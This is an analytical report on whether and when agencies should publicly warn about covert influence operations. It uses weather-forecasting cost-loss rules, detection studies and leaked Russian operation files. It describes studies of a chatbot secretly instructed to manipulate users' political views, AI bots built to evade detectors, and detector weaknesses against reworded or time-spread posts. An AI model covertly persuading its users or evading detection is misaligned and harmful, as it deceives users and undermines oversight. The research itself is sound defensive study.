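On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, American officials said Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. They said the video would show corpses and actors playing mourners. When the Associated Press reporter Matt Lee asked for evidence, the State Department spokesman, Ned Price, pointed to the government's decision to release the information. Jonathan Finer, the deputy national security adviser, said officials didn't know for certain that Russia would choose this option.

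This was a forecast in the full sense, since officials described the fake before anybody had seen it. No video matching the description appeared, though pro-Russian outlets published other staged scenes that month. The announcement would count as a false alarm if it were scored like a tornado warning. Russia may have dropped the plan because everybody was now expecting it, in which case the forecast was a success. Russia might equally have rejected the idea for its own reasons, or the intelligence might have been wrong. Outsiders can't tell which. The invasion supported the broader American warnings about Russia's intentions, but it didn't show whether Russia would ever have made this video.

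Operators, unlike storms, can change their plans in response to a forecast, so a simple false alarm ratio will count some of an agency's best forecasts as false alarms. An agency could partly avoid this by announcing what it knows ("Russia has prepared this option") rather than what it expects to happen.

A Ukrainian warning a month later more clearly came true. In early March, officials warned that Russia might release a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering, and about two weeks later one appeared. Few people seem to have believed it, but Clark and Lewandowsky attribute this largely to the video's poor quality, so it is hard to give the warning much credit.

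### What readers can do with an alert

Researchers have studied some of the possible responses to an alert more than others.

Discounting the claim is the response with the most direct evidence. In the deepfake experiments, people managed it only partly. It is also the hardest response to ask for, because it happens in people's heads and they may not notice that they have failed.

Waiting before sharing is easier. Someone who saw the Talarico video on the evening of 20 October and waited a day could have read Talarico's denial. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help reduce the sharing of false news*, found that people were less willing to share false headlines when they first had to explain how they knew whether a headline was true. But they gave that explanation seconds before deciding whether to share. No published research appears to have tested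 whether an alert asking people to wait until the next day would work.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that people who searched online to check a false story became more likely to believe it, especially when the search returned low-quality pages. Those may be the only pages available a few hours into an operation, so an alert should link directly to the denial or the forensic report instead of telling people to look it up. Van der Linden and colleagues counted clicks on Instagram, but their link led to general material about prebunking, so we can't infer from their count whether readers would follow a link to a denial or forensic report.

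### What a trial of repeated alerts would need

No published trial appears to have tested how repeated alerts about real operations affect people's judgement. The closest may be a 2025 study by Bowles and colleagues, which Linegar and colleagues cite as an example of sustained inoculation. South Africans in the study received fact-checks of assorted rumours over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, and got better at recognising new misinformation. This suggests that regular messages can help, but the result may not apply to alerts that repeatedly tell people somebody is secretly trying to manipulate them.

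A trial of alerts would have to be large, mainly because the possible harm is small for each person. Suppose 60% of people believe a typical true story and weekly alerts lower this to 59%. The usual formula gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) at the 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.59 × 0.41) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 38,000

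The first bracket reflects how sure the researchers want to be, the second measures how much answers vary, and the last figure is the square of the one-point difference. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the sample needed.

| Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Belief in true news falls from 60% to 59% | 38,000 |
| Belief in true news falls from 60% to 58% | 9,500 |
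| Belief in true news falls from 60% to 55% | 1,500 |
| Belief in a fake falls from 30% to 25% | 1,250 |

The last row shows how a trial could mislead its sponsors. With 1,250 people per group, researchers would probably detect a five-point fall in belief in the fakes, but they would miss a one-point fall in belief in true news more than nine times out of ten. They could then honestly report that the alerts worked and that they had found no side effects. Since most news is true, the fall they missed might matter more than the one they detected.

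These numbers assume one answer per person. If each participant rated 20 true stories, and each person's answers were only slightly correlated with each other (0.1), about 5,500 people per group would be enough. The study would also have to allow for people dropping out. Carey and colleagues kept 54% of their American panel to the third survey, and at that rate each group would need about 10,000 people at the start to have 5,500 left.

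The harder problem is that alerts are public, so the control group will hear about them too if newspapers report them. Many people in the group sent alerts also won't open them. If the trial creates only half the intended difference in exposure, the one-point effect becomes half a point, and the required group grows from 38,000 to about 150,000 people. A trial that large is possible, since the European prebunking campaign collected more than 300,000 survey answers. But the trial would cost less before a national system exists, while researchers can still find people who have never received an alert.

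## Can a public alert help the people behind the operation?

The people behind an influence operation can read a public alert and use it, whereas a forecast doesn't affect a hurricane. The alert may bring their claim a larger audience or make them look powerful. They can also learn from an alert how they were caught, or provoke alerts to waste investigators' time.

### A larger audience for the claim

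Most operations reach few people, so much of the public may first hear a claim from an alert about it. The best measurements come from *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used Meta's data on what people saw to study 49 networks that posted about American politics and hid who ran them. Together the networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, about 15% of the American adults active there. But three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, and two of those three apparently used politics only to make money. Among people who saw any of this material in the last 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they saw on Facebook.

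The three large networks owed much of their reach to unconnected accounts that reshared their posts. The study could cover only networks that Meta had caught, so a well-hidden one might have done better.

Matryoshka, the Russian network that inflates its own view counts, is also known as Operation Overload. Oremus and Jiménez (2025) reported in *The Washington Post* on an analysis of 135 of its posts, of which 134 got little attention except from bots. The other, a fake video about the US Agency for International Development, spread widely after Elon Musk reposted it. An agency would have publicised 134 failures if it had warned about every post, and missed the important one if it had ignored them all. Nobody could easily have predicted which post would spread, so an agency would need to watch for someone with a large real audience sharing a fake.

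Journalists have faced the same choice when covering extremists. In *The Oxygen of Amplification*, Phillips (2018) concluded from interviews with 50 people who knew the news media well that even critical coverage had made white nationalists and other manipulators much more visible. One of her tests is whether a story has passed a "tipping point" by spreading beyond the community where it began. Reporting on it earlier will almost certainly spread it that far, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's summary of her advice. The reporters worried just as much about staying silent, since a less careful colleague might cover the story first. These interviews are good evidence of what journalists saw and feared, but they don't measure how many readers first saw a claim in an article debunking it.

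An alert about a fake video can do net harm if it leads enough new people to watch it. Deepfake experiments allow a rough estimate of how many. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, a specific warning removed about 63% of the fake video's effect on viewers. Suppose an alert does the same for everyone who has already seen a fake, and the new viewers it attracts still experience the other 37%. The alert then does net harm if it attracts more than about 1.7 new viewers for each earlier one (0.63 ÷ 0.37).

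An alert doesn't have to show the video, though. If a brief description had only 10% of the video's effect on new readers (an invented figure), the alert could reach about six new readers for each earlier viewer before doing net harm. The calculation also leaves out people who would have seen the fake later anyway, and they are the main reason to warn early. But viewers in the experiment read the warning before the video, and a warning that comes afterwards may work less well.

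Canadian officials made a similar judgement in 2025, without quantifying it, when they declined to name a network of Russian-linked websites that hardly anyone was reading.

### A reputation for power

Sometimes operators gain more from people's fear of an operation than from its content. Facebook, now Meta, called this "perception hacking", or creating the false impression that somebody has hacked or seriously disrupted an election. Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* (2020) describes a case from October 2020 in which Iranian operators emailed Americans using publicly available voter registration data and claimed to have hacked the election. Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of security policy, thought such tricks were becoming more common because operators found it harder to stay hidden for long and could instead exploit the public's expectation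 that interference was everywhere.

Warning the public only that Iran was attacking the election would have helped the Iranians. FBI director Christopher Wray directly countered the false impression that votes might not count by telling people "You should be confident that your vote counts" and advising scepticism about early, unverified claims to the contrary.

Leaked files from a Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, show how useful a frightening reputation can be. The company worked on Doppelganger, an operation that copies the websites of news outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and plants one false story among links to real ones. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the company's files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian news site Delfi. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and discussed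 them in the podcast *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

Rid found a spreadsheet listing 163 press reports about the company's work. In some internal reports, apparently written for its funders, the company boasted about being exposed before giving any figures for what it had done. A promotional video for the Russian presidential administration mentioned the exposure in its first sentence and used the name "Doppelganger", which came from the people who had exposed the operation. Rid concluded that the company's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin, and that its biggest boost came from "the West's own anxious coverage".

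The files are strong evidence that the company used coverage as sales material, but much weaker evidence that coverage brought in more money. They don't show that coverage changed any votes. Rid himself found the company's record-keeping so poor that he couldn't take its claims of credit as proof that it had done anything. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), two Lund University researchers who also analysed the leak, argued in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* that the company is part of a long-term information war backed by the Russian state. If so, the Kremlin might have kept paying without the coverage. But they too criticised earlier work by people who expose such campaigns.

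The company also set targets that it could claim to have met without doing much. *'Engineering Human Souls'*, a 2026 newsletter article by pdjukes on the leaked files, describes a document that defined success in Germany as the far-right AfD reaching 20% in the polls. A contractor can take credit for a poll result even if it changed nobody's mind, and an official alert that exaggerated the contractor's influence would support that claim. An alert estimating that few real people saw the material would do little to promote the contractor, although faked view counts make such estimates difficult.

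### Bait for fact-checkers

Operation Overload's operators email newsrooms and fact-checkers with links to their own fake videos and ask whether the videos are real. They want to use up investigators' time and get them to publish debunks, which carry the claims to new readers. *Operation Overload*, a 2024 investigation by the Finnish software company CheckFirst, found that the operators had targeted more than 800 organisations with nearly 2,400 tweets and over 200 emails. In its third report, CheckFirst counted over 700 more emails since September 2024 and nearly 600 separate fakes, many of them made with AI.

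The first investigation also found more than 250 fact-checks and debunks that mentioned the fakes, and CheckFirst concluded that the operation had achieved its goals in its first months. That conclusion is fair if the goal was press coverage. But CheckFirst counted articles rather than readers, and some readers may have learned from those articles to distrust the operation.

The trick worked less well once fact-checkers knew about it. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, staff at the Croatian fact-checking site Faktograf recall mistaking the first few emails for genuine requests. A Serbian fact-checker noticed that the messages always came in English and used words like "scandal" and "shock". Fact-checkers warned one another, shared examples and learned to ignore the emails. These are the impressions of a few newsrooms, but they suggest that professionals can make such emails less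 effective by warning one another, without telling the public about any particular fake.

According to the same newsletter article, the Social Design Agency's files describe physical provocations staged to dominate the news, including severed pigs' heads marked "Macron" and left outside mosques in Paris. Newsrooms can hardly ignore such an event, so an official who knows who staged it has little reason to worry that an alert will amplify it and good reason to speak quickly.

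### Decoys for detection systems

An operator could also try to trigger false alerts. Two researchers at the German Aerospace Center, Kosack and Krüger, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, analyse this risk for a system they designed on paper. The system would work in three steps:

- AI tools flag suspicious posts on sensitive topics such as elections.
- The system collects data on the accounts that share them, including their location, age and connections.
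- It issues an alert if the combination matches the pattern of a disinformation campaign.

A decoy only has to match the pattern, not persuade anybody, so operators can make one carelessly and cheaply. Generative AI lowers the cost further. Kosack and Krüger think this makes such attacks more likely, but they give no example of one.

Suppose an adversary builds 40 decoys to fool the hypothetical agency from earlier in this report, which issued 15 correct alerts and 10 false alarms in a year. If 30 of the decoys trigger alerts, the agency's false alarms would rise from 10 to 40, because each of those alerts announces a campaign to persuade voters that doesn't exist.

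| | No decoys | 30 decoys trigger alerts | Analysts stop 20 of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| False alarms | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| False alarm ratio | 40% | 73% | 57% |

Kosack and Krüger's remedy is to have a human expert decide whether a suspected campaign is plausible before an alert goes out. They admit that analysts under time pressure may simply approve whatever the system recommends. Even a correct check takes time, so a decoy that never triggers an alert can still delay an alert about a real campaign.

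A more subtle decoy would praise a candidate in order to get caught. The alert might then make voters think less of that candidate for having foreign help, as the operator intended. There seems to be no documented case of this, but the argument over whether China was helping Mark Carney shows how it could work.

### Lessons for the next attempt

A detailed alert can show operators what to change. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), from ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, describes two of the operation's bot networks on X. One makes all its reposts within the same minute, and the other makes one repost a minute for hours. These details help platforms and other researchers find more of the accounts, but the operators can also use them to see that they should vary their timing. Somebody could also use the details to build a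 decoy.

It is harder to show that operators learn from exposure. In a 2024 update, CheckFirst found that its widely read first report hadn't discouraged the operators, who had turned to the American election and added fake TikTok videos and AI-generated material. But they might have done this anyway, since an election was approaching and the tools were getting cheaper. In 2025 the share of posts impersonating media organisations rose from 50% to 70% in one quarter. ISD thought this was probably because the operators wanted to produce material faster.

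The operators have also kept some of their most recognisable habits. According to Meduza, Matryoshka was still putting the logos of real news outlets on its videos in autumn 2026, and the videos now included deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher. An operator who wants fact-checkers to find the fakes has little reason to disguise them. Operators who depend on secrecy, like the Iranians who invented seven journalists, probably have more to learn from an alert.

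An agency could tell voters what the trick will look like, but share its own methods for linking accounts only with platforms and trusted researchers. However, the public then couldn't check the agency's attribution.

### What exposure costs the operators

But operators can also lose accounts, money and cover when they are exposed. The figures are clearest for accounts. X had removed 73% of the Overload posts that ISD sampled in the second quarter of 2025, up from 20% in the first, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. The platforms may have been watching more closely after repeated exposure, or the operation may have become so predictable that automatic filters caught it. Either way, a private report to the platforms might have done as much as a public alert.

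Exposure has also led to sanctions. In July 2023 the European Union sanctioned seven people and five entities over Doppelganger. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a research group, says that reports by Meta and the French service VIGINUM prompted such measures. It judged that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" the operation. Each exposure also took up defenders' staff time, brought legal fees and sometimes put researchers at risk. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed a newer leak and found that the Social Design Agency had survived the sanctions.

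Rid's evidence about cover is more encouraging. During the Cold War, Soviet operators tried above all to trick journalists, whose reports could spread a forgery to a huge audience. The Social Design Agency seems to have given that up and instead builds copies of news websites, which reach far fewer people. Rid thinks the United States had become a harder target than in 2016, partly because journalists had learned to watch for disinformation, although political polarisation also made it easier to exploit. Awareness hasn't stopped operators from fooling the press completely, since real outlets published stories by the invented Iranian journalists in 2026.

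Alerts to platforms, governments and newsrooms cause most of these setbacks for the operators. ISD recommends disrupting operations with limited reach instead of exposing them. It would report on Overload again only if the operation attracted real users or changed tactics, or if large datasets showed patterns that could help people detect it. The case for also warning the public depends more on what happens when nobody answers the claim.

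### What fills the silence

Keeping quiet about a claim was easier when newspapers and broadcasters decided what most people heard. In *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification*, Phillips (2024) revisited her earlier advice and noted that millions of people now get their information from platforms such as TikTok. A falsehood that mainstream outlets ignore can still circulate widely among the people most likely to believe it, while everyone else is less aware of it. She offered no new rule and said she was still trying to make sense of the problem.

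Chatbots make silence riskier because they can repeat the operators' claim when there is little other information on the topic, as several did in the Talarico case. Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that appearing in a chatbot's answer gave the claim more authority than a post would have.

Some operators try to fill these gaps. The newer Social Design Agency files describe "Project 2026", a plan to use Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to shape people's understanding of politics and chatbots' answers about it. *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes a larger effort, the Pravda network, which runs hundreds of websites that pose as local news portals. These sites have published millions of articles, many copied from Russian state media.

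An alert would help much more when a chatbot searches the web before answering, because one clear page from a trusted source could change its answer as soon as the search finds it. If a model has absorbed thousands of false articles during training, a single page will probably make little difference unless the chatbot also searches. An alert can also create a problem by prompting people to ask chatbots about a claim they hadn't heard before, so the page should be online before any notification goes out.

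The Talarico case shows what chatbots did without an authoritative answer, but it doesn't show that an official page would have fixed the problem. Researchers could test this with little effort by asking several chatbots the same question every hour before and after an agency publishes a page. AI companies could also reduce the need for alerts. Brandt wants chatbots to tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines do.

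### Describing the trick without repeating the claim

An agency could limit amplification by explaining how a fake works and leaving out what it alleges. Phillips recommends asking whether readers would learn something useful from a debunk, such as how manipulators use humour. CheckFirst urges journalists not to report on isolated Overload fakes without describing the wider campaign. Both recommendations come from experience with manipulators, not from trials comparing messages that explain a fake's technique with messages that repeat its claim. The prebunking videos taught techniques through fictional examples, but their effects outside the laboratory were mostly small.

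People who have already seen the Talarico video need to know that this accusation is false, and they can't learn that from an alert that leaves out the claim. A chatbot or search engine is also unlikely to find a page about "fake accuser videos" when a voter asks whether a former pupil accused Talarico of abuse.

An agency could avoid this by putting less detail in the notification than on the page it links to. A notification sent to everyone might say that a fake video about a Texas Senate candidate uses a real man's identity, and that the man says he isn't in it. The linked page could name Talarico, state in its first line that the former pupil never accused him, and include the words people are likely to search for. People who hadn't heard the accusation would learn its details only if they followed the link. Anyone who had seen the video could find a direct answer by searching or asking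 a chatbot.

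## How sure should a forecaster be before issuing an alert?

An agency usually has to decide whether to issue an alert before it knows whether the operation is real. Weather forecasters face the same uncertainty. They use a simple rule to decide how sure to be, comparing the cost of acting on a warning with the loss from having no warning.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run up the hill, a cry of "wolf" costs $60. A wolf that reaches the flock kills three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10% (60 ÷ 600), even though up to nine in ten of his cries could then be false.

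### The cost-loss rule for alerts

The villagers save every sheep if they come. An alert about a fake video prevents only part of the harm, so the rule needs one more term:

- p is the probability that the operation is real.
- C is the cost of issuing the alert.
- L is the harm the operation does if nobody warns the public.
- e is the share of that harm the alert prevents.

If the agency stays silent, the expected harm is pL. If it issues the alert, it pays C for certain and still expects the harm that the alert fails to prevent, which is p(1 − e)L. The alert is the better choice when

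C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, so the agency should warn when

p > C ÷ (eL)

C and L can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. In this invented example, the unit is a thousand voters left with a false belief. The operation would mislead 20,000 voters, so L = 20. The alert would leave 2,000 voters worse informed, because some would come to doubt true news and others would first hear the false claim from the alert, so C = 2. If the alert prevents a quarter of the operation's harm, the threshold is 2 ÷ (0.25 × 20) = 0.4, and the agency should be at least 40% sure before issuing it.

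| Share of harm prevented (e) | How sure the agency should be |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% |

An alert that does little good therefore needs stronger evidence. If an alert is only 10% effective, its benefit just equals the damage it does, even when the agency is certain the operation is real. If it is less effective than that, the agency should never issue it. Officials can send a vague, cautious notice on weaker evidence than a detailed one only if the vague notice also does much less damage.

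A value of 25% is plausible for e, the share of harm an alert prevents. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, a specific warning removed about 63% of the fake video's effect on people who read the warning before watching. If an alert worked equally well and 40% of the eventual audience (a guess) read it in time, it would prevent about 25% of the harm.

The formula uses the same cost, C, whether the alert is right or wrong, but a false alarm that discredits a real accusation has a higher cost. If a correct alert has cost C₁ and a false one has cost C₀, the threshold becomes C₀ ÷ (C₀ + eL − C₁). With C₁ = 2 and C₀ = 6, the threshold rises from 40% to 67%.

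Roulston and Smith also modelled the cry-wolf effect, in which people comply less as warnings become less reliable. Under one simple assumption about how quickly compliance falls, the best threshold for a cheap precaution against a large loss was about 58%. The UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the basic rule. But accounting for the cry-wolf effect made little difference when events were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, because few forecasts gave a high enough probability to persuade them to act.

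The adjustment for alerts is probably small. False alarms weakened responses by about 8% in the British forecasting game, and reducing e by the same amount would raise the threshold only from 40% to about 43%.

### The price of waiting

Investigators become surer of a case as they work on it, but an alert does less good the more people have already seen the fake. The figures below are invented, with C = 2 and L = 20 as before.

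| Hours after the first post | Probability it is real | Share of harm prevented | Threshold | Expected gain from alerting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 40% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 24 | 65% | 25% | 40% | 1.25 |
| 48 | 95% | 10% | 100% | −0.1 |

*The gain is peL − C, in thousands of voters.*

In this case, the agency does best to act at 12 hours, when it is only 50% sure. By the time it is 95% sure, the alert is no longer worth issuing. The result would change if false alarms did a lot of harm or if the fake spread slowly, as the campaign against Joe Tay did in Canada. But if the agency always had to wait for high confidence, its alerts would be well supported but mostly too late.

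### Why most flags are wrong

Reaching 40% is hard because covert operations probably make up only a small part of the suspicious material online.

Suppose investigators look at 1,000 clusters of similar claims, 10 of which are covertly driven. Their detector catches 90% of the real operations and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 clusters. (These figures are invented too.)

| | Covertly driven | Ordinary | Share that are real |
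|---|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Left after human review | 9 | 4.95 | 65% |

Only 9 ÷ 58.5, or about 15%, of the detector's flags are correct, even though the detector sounds accurate. This is well below the 40% threshold, so an agency that published every flag would do more harm than good. If reviewers then remove 90% of the false flags and keep all the correct ones, about 65% of the remaining cases are real. That is above the 40% threshold but just below the 67% needed when a false alarm does three times as much harm as a correct alert.

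Using odds makes it easier to add further evidence to the calculation. The odds that a random cluster is covertly driven are 10 to 990, or about 0.01. A flag from the detector is 18 times as likely for a real operation as for an ordinary cluster (90% ÷ 5%), which raises the odds to 0.18. The review multiplies them by 10, to 1.8. One more independent clue that is five times as likely in real operations as in ordinary clusters would raise them to about 9, or a 90% probability. An example might be that the accounts had earlier shared fakes from a known operator, as in the Talarico case. Such a clue can help an agency more than a slightly better detector.

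These percentages are also averages. Some flags will rest on much better evidence than others, so the agency should compare each case with the threshold separately. It can use a lower threshold for a message with a lower cost. A private notice to newsrooms that had a cost of only 0.5 and prevented as much harm would be worth sending at 10%. Even unreviewed flags would then qualify on average, although editors might soon tire of a source that was wrong five times out of six.

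### How investigators find operations

Most detection methods look for accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. These accounts may post the same text or links, post at the same moments, or make the same points in different words. Many researchers now also study what accounts do, regardless of what their messages mean, according to the review of earlier work in *Beyond Content* (2026). Investigators then add evidence from outside the posts, such as an account's history, a platform's login records or an AI company's logs.

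Researchers find it hard to measure how well these methods work because they rarely know which accounts on a real platform belong to an operation. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) addressed this by adding invented campaigns to a collected archive, without posting anything to Telegram itself. The archive held 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Iran-Israel conflicts. A language model wrote the campaigns, each of which used 5 to 20 fake channels. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with one or four posts pushing the campaign's claim.

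| What the detector looks for | Score when the campaign is careless | What the operator changes | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect when channels copy each other | Rewords each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Perfect when posts carry the same link | Drops the link | No use |
| Matching times | 0.95–0.97 when all post within five minutes | Spreads posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
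| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | Posts vaguer claims once a day | 0.87–0.94 |

*The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5.*

The older methods fail against changes that an operator with a language model can make with almost no effort. Comparing the meanings of posts works much better. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, including those in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

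The scores of 0.87 to 0.94 for quiet campaigns are misleadingly high. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels, compared with no more than 0.3% for the louder campaigns.

Putting these error rates into the example of 1,000 clusters gives very different results:

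| | Real flags | False flags | Share real | Share real after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud campaign | 8 | 3 | 73% | 96% |
| Quiet campaign | 8 | 164 | 5% | 33% |

An agency could announce the loud campaigns almost directly from the detector's output. It couldn't announce the quiet ones even after the review, because 33% is below the 40% threshold. These results are only a rough guide to real operations. The invented channels had two weeks of history, while real operators often use older accounts that are harder to spot. Real operators may also make mistakes that the experiment didn't include.

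The detector wrongly flagged some political groups more often than others. For the quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 16% of the pro-Russian ones, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. A method based on shared wording erred in the other direction during the war of June 2025, when it wrongly flagged five of only eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies look coordinated because their posts are alike. A warning agency that relied on such a detector could accuse one side much more often than another without intending to.

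Ordinary people who agree with one another can also look coordinated. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram run by language models, in which some channels outside an influence campaign picked up and repeated its claims. A detector flagged several of these channels as members of the campaign. A real agency could likewise accuse people whom an operation had fooled.

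All the detectors failed in that simulation because posts from its ordinary channels were about 40 times as alike in meaning as posts from real channels. The same could gradually happen on real platforms as more people write with AI help.

Studies of individual accounts are no more reassuring. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares 1,140 coordinated AI bots with 1,140 genuine accounts and finds that the two groups varied their actions over time to a similar degree. Some campaigns were also hard to tell from ordinary accounts, possibly because they employed people. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) offers more hope, since its AI personas were too consistent across topics, which a detector could look for. But the test covered only eight personas writing short replies in English, and operators could adapt.

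Speed is the other difficulty. Analyses of whole campaigns often look backwards and are hard to use in real time, according to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026). La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, describe the same problem with AI detectors, which also adapt poorly to new tactics. They study bots that learn by trial and error to balance influence against the risk of getting caught. A detector trained on last year's campaigns may perform worse against such bots than its published accuracy suggests.

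### How much harm does an operation do?

L is harder to estimate than p. An L of 20 would fit the Talarico video if there was one Texas voter for every ten of its 857,000 first-day views, and if a quarter of those voters believed it. Both fractions are guesses, and a voter can believe an accusation without changing their vote because of it.

Few past operations have a measured effect on opinions, and many clearly achieved little. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) describes a Polish campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and stopped within a couple of hours. In May 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, and the Facebook invitation to one reportedly encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters came to that rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. But also in 2016, Russian military intelligence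 stole and released emails from the Democratic National Committee, and the party's chair resigned.

An average can mislead, because nine operations that each do 1 unit of harm and one that does 191 also average 20. With C and e unchanged, the agency should never issue an alert about any of the nine, but should issue one about the tenth if it is even 5% sure. Most of a warning system's value may therefore come from spotting the rare operation that is about to spread.

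Studies of AI persuasion give a better idea of how far an operation could shift the views of each person it reaches. Survey experiments with 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against stronger persuaders, including four world debating champions. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did.

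AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which would help someone running an influence operation.

Among participants the researchers questioned again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than the same one months earlier. The researchers also paid their participants, whereas an operator would have to find people willing to argue with a stranger for 15 minutes.

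Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that arrangement. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used a normal chatbot during those weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

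| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point (not significant) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. But rarity isn't the whole explanation, because people whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and their views moved no further. A passing sentence or two is probably much less persuasive than a full argument.

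Users were also slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

This experiment most closely resembles an operation in which a company secretly instructs its own chatbot. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a shocking video, whose whole message takes a minute to watch. If seeing the Talarico video shifted votes by only 1 percentage point, the effect among 85,700 Texas viewers would be about 860 votes, enough to matter only in a very close race. An accusation of sexual assault might well have a larger effect.

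Campaigns can also harm the people they use or target, as they did the real former pupil and Joe Tay, however many voters change their minds. A false voting date can cause each person who believes it to miss the vote. An alert about the date could work unusually well because it gives readers a fact to act on. If it prevented 75% of the harm, with C and L as before, the threshold would fall to about 13%.

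### Scales of severity

Hurricane forecasters summarise a storm's danger with the Saffir–Simpson scale, which runs from 1 to 5 according to sustained wind speed. They can estimate this speed while the storm is still at sea. The scale leaves out flooding, so a storm in a low category can still kill many people. The Enhanced Fujita scale for tornadoes runs from 0 to 5, but surveyors assign the rating afterwards by estimating the wind speed from the damage.

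Influence operations have nothing as simple as wind speed. Nimmo's Breakout Scale uses how far the material has travelled beyond the community where the operators planted it:

1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It either spreads to other communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without spreading.
3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
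5. Celebrities or politicians repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

An operation's category can rise or fall over time. Nimmo thinks exposure is especially urgent at category three, because operations rarely stay there long before they either stall or reach the news. An agency could therefore treat category three as a practical sign that L is about to rise. It would have to decide, however, whether a newspaper article exposing a fake counts as mainstream coverage. If it does, the agency could push an operation from category three to four by warning about it.

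*A framework for information incidents* (2021), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, uses more kinds of evidence. It has five levels, from "business as normal" to an emergency that dominates the work of everyone responding. Each level has indicators for engagement, reach, amplification, harm and the strain on responders' resources. Early claims in 2019 that 5G masts were dangerous rated level 2. They would have risen to level 3 in 2020, when the claims merged with rumours about COVID-19 and people vandalised masts. False claims that the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris was arson rated level 3 from the start.

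| Scale | What it measures | When experts can assign it |
|---|---|---|
| Saffir–Simpson | Wind speed | Before landfall |
| Enhanced Fujita | Damage | After the tornado |
| Breakout Scale | Where the material has spread | During the operation, after each jump |
| Full Fact's levels | Spread, harm and strain on responders | During the incident |

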